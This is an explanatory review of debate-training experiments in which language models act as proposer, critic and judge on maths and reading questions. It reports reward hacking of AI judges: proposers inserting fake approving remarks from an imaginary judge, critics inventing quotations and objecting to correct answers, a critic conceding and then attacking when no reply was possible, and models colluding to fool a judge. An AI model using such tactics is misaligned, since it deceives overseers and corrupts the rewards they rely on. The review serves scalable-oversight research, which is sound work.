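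The results after the peak matter more, because a developer who has no true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training without a critic. In that setup, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's coefficient steadily declined. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the coefficient held up for much longer.

Debate took longer to reach its peak. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer.

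### What the debaters learned to write

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters, one at a time, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 is finished before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the letters that remain. The proposer answered 128, the number of possible subsets of the first seven letters, because it assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 straight after lunch. But letter 9 may already be finished, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others,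 so the correct answer is 704. The real judge accepted the proposer's solution, which included remarks from an imaginary critic who found no flaws and an imaginary judge who praised the logic.

With a critic in the game, this kind of hacking didn't appear, although the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped. It also learned to complain about the wording of problems, for example that a question didn't specify whether numbers were real or complex. These complaints sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

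The critic's instructions made no lasting difference. One critic was told to be an honest broker who confirms correct solutions, and another was told to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, both objected to nearly everything, as the reward encouraged.

In preliminary runs, frozen critics, which didn't train along with the proposer, did no better than having no critic at all. In the best-of-*n* results, by contrast, an ordinary critic helped and a more selective one added little. This difference may be because a proposer in reinforcement learning has time to learn what a frozen critic misses.

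Kenton and colleagues tried two other ways to protect the judge, and neither worked. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than showing it a single solution. Asking the proposer to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the judge's verdicts later deteriorated faster.

They also found that hacking carries over easily to new problems. When the judge set the rewards, the proposer earned almost as much on new problems as on the training problems. The gap was much larger when the rewards were based on true answers. They reason that a trick that fools the judge may work on any problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. A few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect the proposer's behaviour on all the rest.

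### A weaker judge and an extra reply

The team switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words to test how heavily debate depends on the judge's own ability. With these limits, the judge could probably not solve the problems alone.

Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. One critique slowed the decline, and a critique followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, proposal accuracy nearly matched its level under the normal judge with a single critique. The coefficient fell at a similar rate in both cases but started lower for the weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. The payoff model partly supports this, since the sign of 1 - *a* - *b* determines what a proposer learns and its size affects how fast.

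The rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already reliable without it. Elasky and colleagues had also found that rebuttals helped little without training.

The arguments were poor. Against the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, accused the proposer of misreading the problem and wrote in capitals. The proposer also used capitals and made accusations in its rebuttals. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read both sides. In one debate, the critic told the judge to look closely at a correct derivative. The proposer explained why it was correct, and the judge accepted the solution.

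A rebuttal adds information, but it also gives the proposer the last word. The experiment can't show which of these helped.

### Debaters told to mislead

In another experiment, the proposer was instructed to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it complied, though not always skilfully; one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Accuracy started far below normal, but training raised it to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues think the proposer found it easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer.

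Without a critic, the recovery didn't last. When the judge was weakened, the proposer took about 20% of the training run to start ignoring its instructions and then began hacking the judge.

The team also instructed the critic to mislead the weakened judge by attacking correct solutions and defending wrong ones. The critic still invented errors after training, and the judge's verdicts became worse than with an ordinary critic. The proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy.

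These are mild tests, as the authors acknowledge. A model can easily learn to ignore an instruction in its prompt when doing so earns more reward. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to change.

### Convincing the judge of the truth

The critic's reward levelled off early in the main runs, possibly because the critic couldn't get any better at recognising wrong answers. To test this, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained critics using the true answers.

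One critic just had to label each solution as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another received a reward only when the judge reached the right verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. This second critic improved slowly.

The critic could evidently recognise errors, so the difficulty was getting the judge to act on them. The judge may have been too noisy to give the critic a clear signal, or too unlikely to change its initial verdict. Either problem would reduce the reward an honest critic can get for a good argument. In an ordinary debate, the critic can also increase its reward by attacking correct solutions, which may be easier to learn.

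### What word limits prevent and what they cost

All of the successful debate runs limited the length of critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs without a limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long objections and proposal accuracy then collapsed. In the published experiments, the judge was also instructed to ignore persuasive language and to examine critiques carefully, because the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues consider judge hacking the default result of debate training with current models unless something restrains the players.

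The team tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words for the critic. A critic that exceeded the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess, but its private reasoning had no length limit. Accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate.

A 150-word limit on critiques does little harm when an error is easy to explain. In the problem about the secretary, which came from a run with no critic, a critic could have pointed out in one sentence that letter 9 might already be finished. But proving that a final answer is wrong may require a long calculation, and a critic that can't fit it within the limit may fail to convince the judge.

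The word limit on critiques makes the judge reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge rejects 99% of wrong answers and 96% of correct ones when critiques are unlimited. A correct answer is then only 3 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one. If a word limit lowers these rejection rates to 75% and 15%, the advantage rises to 60 points, even though the judge now accepts a quarter of the wrong answers.

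Those wrong answers could become more common as training continues, because a proposer that learns which errors take more than 150 words to expose has an incentive to make them. Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy with debate levelled off below the upper limit, so it is hard to say whether such errors contributed.

More turns might recover some of the lost detail. In the 2018 proposal, debaters make many short statements that gradually narrow the dispute. A debater limited to a single 150-word critique has to find the error, explain it and show that it changes the answer.

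### Qwen debaters and a judge that rejected correct answers

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, as both proposer and critic. They took the problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of school competition questions. In the shorter of two debate formats, the critic responded once to the proposal. The longer format added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the critic.

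The two judges were Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller than the debaters' Qwen model, and an untrained copy of that Qwen model. Each training step had 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems, and cost about $2.50, so a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

With the Llama judge, both formats raised proposal accuracy more than consultancy did but less than training on true answers. With the Qwen judge, all four methods gave similar results, because that judge was nearly perfect at the start and a critic had little to add.

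In the longer format, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The same thing happened to the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh, emotional language, often calling it incomplete or not a proper proof. In the longer format, it also learned a tactic that Wells and colleagues call a back-stab, in which it first said that the proposal looked correct and then attacked it in the final response, when the proposer could no longer reply.

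Proposers kept improving because the judge still accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones, so *a* + *b* remained below 1. The training method also helped by comparing each proposal's reward with the average reward of eight attempts at the same problem, which let a proposer learn even when the judge rejected most attempts.

A judge can be too strict for the proposer to learn from. Suppose the judge gives a single yes-or-no verdict, accepts 12% of correct proposals and 2% of wrong ones, and four of the proposer's eight attempts at a problem are correct. The judge then rejects all eight 55% of the time, and when it does, the proposer learns nothing from that problem. If the judge eventually rejects every attempt, the proposer stops learning altogether.

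These results come from a single random seed, though other runs by the team looked similar. The researchers also put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts. They present the results as an illustration and don't claim to have measured how much better debate is.

### Payment for attacking and the last word

Wells and colleagues give two reasons for the false objections. The critic gains whenever the judge rejects a proposal and has no separate reason to be honest, and it speaks last in both formats. Kenton and colleagues noticed a similar advantage in their experiments, since the critic can adapt its objection to a solution that is already fixed.

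Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind worry less about a dishonest critic, because after training a developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. In their view, the critic may even lie, as long as the proposer's answers turn out correct and aligned.

This comparison has two problems. First, a critic that wins by writing in capital letters has less incentive to look for real mistakes. Second, the proposer and critic in the DeepMind runs were the same model, so the model keeps what it learned from making the critic's statements even if those statements are discarded. Kenton and colleagues want future work to examine whether debate training reduces deception.

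Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer can show that an objection is false. Suppose a false objection raises the chance that the judge rejects a correct answer from 10% to 40%, and the proposer can expose it 20% of the time. The penalty then has to be more than 1.5 times the reward for winning for honesty to be the better strategy. If the judge also mistakes 10% of real objections for false ones, an honest critic facing a penalty of that size loses an average of 15% of the reward for winning per objection, so the critic may keep quiet about flaws that the judge finds hard to follow.

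The penalty also depends on someone recognising that the objection is false. If that is the judge's job, the wording that convinced the judge may also keep the judge from penalising the objection. Wu et al. avoid this by having an external validator check their critic's claims, but many questions have no such check.

Another suggestion is for both sides to write their final statements simultaneously. The critic could then no longer tailor its final statement to the proposer's, but it could still save its main attack for that statement, and the proposer would have to guess the attack. A rule against new arguments in final statements would address the back-stab more directly, if the judge enforced it.

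Wells and colleagues don't know whether such changes would make the protocol robust or whether critics would just find a subtler trick after each one.

### Why the two teams' results differ

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Problems at the start of training | Debaters solve slightly under two thirds | Debaters solve most |
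| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words |
| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer if there is a rebuttal | Critic |
| Judge during training | Fairly stable with a critic | Rejects more correct answers |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and recognise most wrong solutions. Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens for this reason, which left it room to improve but made it artificially weak. The Gemini debaters, by contrast, still had to learn both to solve their problems and to criticise solutions.

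The share of correct proposals could well affect what a critic learns. If 90% are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors wins about 10% of debates against an accurate judge, and almost all its further gains must come from false objections. If 65% are correct, it can win up to 35% by objecting only to real errors. It therefore has more to gain from finding them, though false objections are still rewarded if the judge accepts them.

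But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's critic also hacked the judge when it had no word limit. DeepMind restrained this tendency by limiting length, while the Qwen critic could write about four times as much as DeepMind's most generous limit allowed. Neither team tested the other's problems under its own rules, so the effects of difficulty, length and choice of models can't be separated.

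The studies also focus on different kinds of hacking. Kenton and colleagues mainly wanted to stop proposers from getting wrong answers accepted, and a critic achieved that. Wells and colleagues report that critics got correct answers rejected. These findings are compatible, because a critic can reduce false acceptances while increasing false rejections.

It is less clear why accuracy kept rising for Wells and colleagues but collapsed in DeepMind's runs without a word limit. DeepMind's critic won almost every debate, which left hardly any difference between the rewards for correct and wrong answers. The Llama judge still distinguished somewhat between correct and wrong answers, though a longer run might have removed that difference too.

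Carro and colleagues, reviewing both studies in October 2026, call debate a promising way to train models but consider judge exploitation an unsolved problem.

### Training prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models under the protocol in which a critic, called the estimator, gives probabilities for the proposer's sub-claims. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset used in many earlier experiments. The proposer and estimator began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Two stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the oracle, with a majority vote over repeated checks.

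Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every round of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the oracle's answers. They measured the error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it was false). They updated the proposer by reinforcement learning after every fifth round.

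Neither the proposer nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend. In a sample debate from a later run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%, even though it was given the passage. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence, a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model's, remained almost flat.

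The sub-claims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to settle. If a sub-claim doesn't bear on the answer, even a correct verdict on it gives the proposer no useful feedback, and the estimator has no consistent pattern to learn.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. They argue that reinforcement learning can't necessarily find honest strategies, even when the rewards favour honesty in theory. This is true in general, but their experiment is weak evidence that this protocol is especially hard to learn.

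Guan and Hou's main runs lasted at most 100 rounds, so the proposer received at most 20 updates. By comparison, a 100-step run by Wells and colleagues used more than 51,000 debates and updated the debaters at every step. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, with similar results. The larger model took four days to complete 120 rounds. They list model size, computing power and shallow debates among their study's limitations.

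Guan and Hou's training also differed from the theory of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the estimator's payoff is the opposite of the proposer's and the oracle judges only the final sub-claim. Guan and Hou gave the estimator its own score and used oracle labels for intermediate sub-claims. This should have made the estimator's task easier, but it still failed to learn, which suggests that the model was too weak for the questions or that the labels were too noisy.

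The results therefore apply mainly to small models that can't yet split a claim sensibly. They don't show whether deliberately hidden flaws would defeat a capable estimator, because Guan and Hou didn't include arguments with such flaws. For a next attempt, they advise making the oracle's labels reliable, selecting coherent sub-claims and training the estimator on them before letting the two sides compete.

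### Bad equilibria and good ones that training misses

Debaters may behave poorly after training because the judge and the rules make that behaviour the best available strategy, in which case better training only makes it more common. Alternatively, an honest strategy may earn more reward, but training hasn't found it. A developer should change the rules or the judge in the first case and improve the training in the second.

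DeepMind's runs without word limits look like a bad equilibrium. The critic could win almost every debate by writing more, so training gave it no incentive to stop. Because the proposer lost whatever it answered, it wasn't rewarded for being right. Limiting the critique's length restored the reward for correct answers, which more training under the old rules would not have done.

Guan and Hou's proposer barely changed during training, so its behaviour is weak evidence of where the game's equilibria are. Their abstract describes agents converging to degenerate strategies, but the proposer may simply not have learned. The DeepMind critic that was rewarded for leading the judge to the truth had a milder version of this problem. It improved only slowly, even though its reward was suitable and its model could recognise wrong answers.

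The false objections in Wells and colleagues' runs are harder to classify. They were probably a good strategy for the critic, since the judge accepted them. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads the proposer to answer almost all questions correctly. A protocol can therefore succeed with a dishonest critic, as long as correct proposals keep enough of an advantage. The definition has to cover every equilibrium because a game can have both an honest and a dishonest one, and training might reach either.

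A developer could distinguish the two causes by testing an honest strategy against the trained opponent. Suppose 70 of 100 proposals are correct. The table shows how many debates each of two critics wins against the same proposer and judge, again with invented figures.

| Critic | Wins against 30 wrong proposals | Wins against 70 correct proposals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only to wrong proposals | 25 | 7 | 32 |
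| Objects to everything, judge easily swayed | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| Objects to everything, judge distrusts bluffs | 20 | 4 | 24 |

With the easily swayed judge, objecting to everything wins 20 more debates than honest criticism, so an honest critic would stop being honest if training continued. The honest critic does better with the distrustful judge, so a trained critic that still objected to everything would have missed a better strategy. A developer needs the true answers to build the honest critic, and so would have to run this test on questions with known answers, like DeepMind's mathematics problems.

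The win rate between the current proposer and critic can stay constant while both improve, so it doesn't show whether training has settled. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The proposer stopped improving consistently about 40% of the way through training, and the critic about 25% of the way through.

They also saw no clear cycles. In a cycle, each side keeps adapting to the other's latest habit, as Alice and Bob might with the two lemmas. Each update can improve a side's play against its current opponent without bringing either side closer to the equilibrium.

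This suggests that DeepMind's debaters had reached a fairly stable pair of strategies. It doesn't rule out a better strategy that neither had tried, because the comparison included only versions of the debaters that training had produced.

Debaters may also fail to reach an equilibrium because they aren't trying to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge, and that even in theory, debate guarantees accurate verdicts only when both sides try as hard as they can. They propose starting debate training while models are still unlikely to collude, so that the rewards can discourage collusion before it becomes established.
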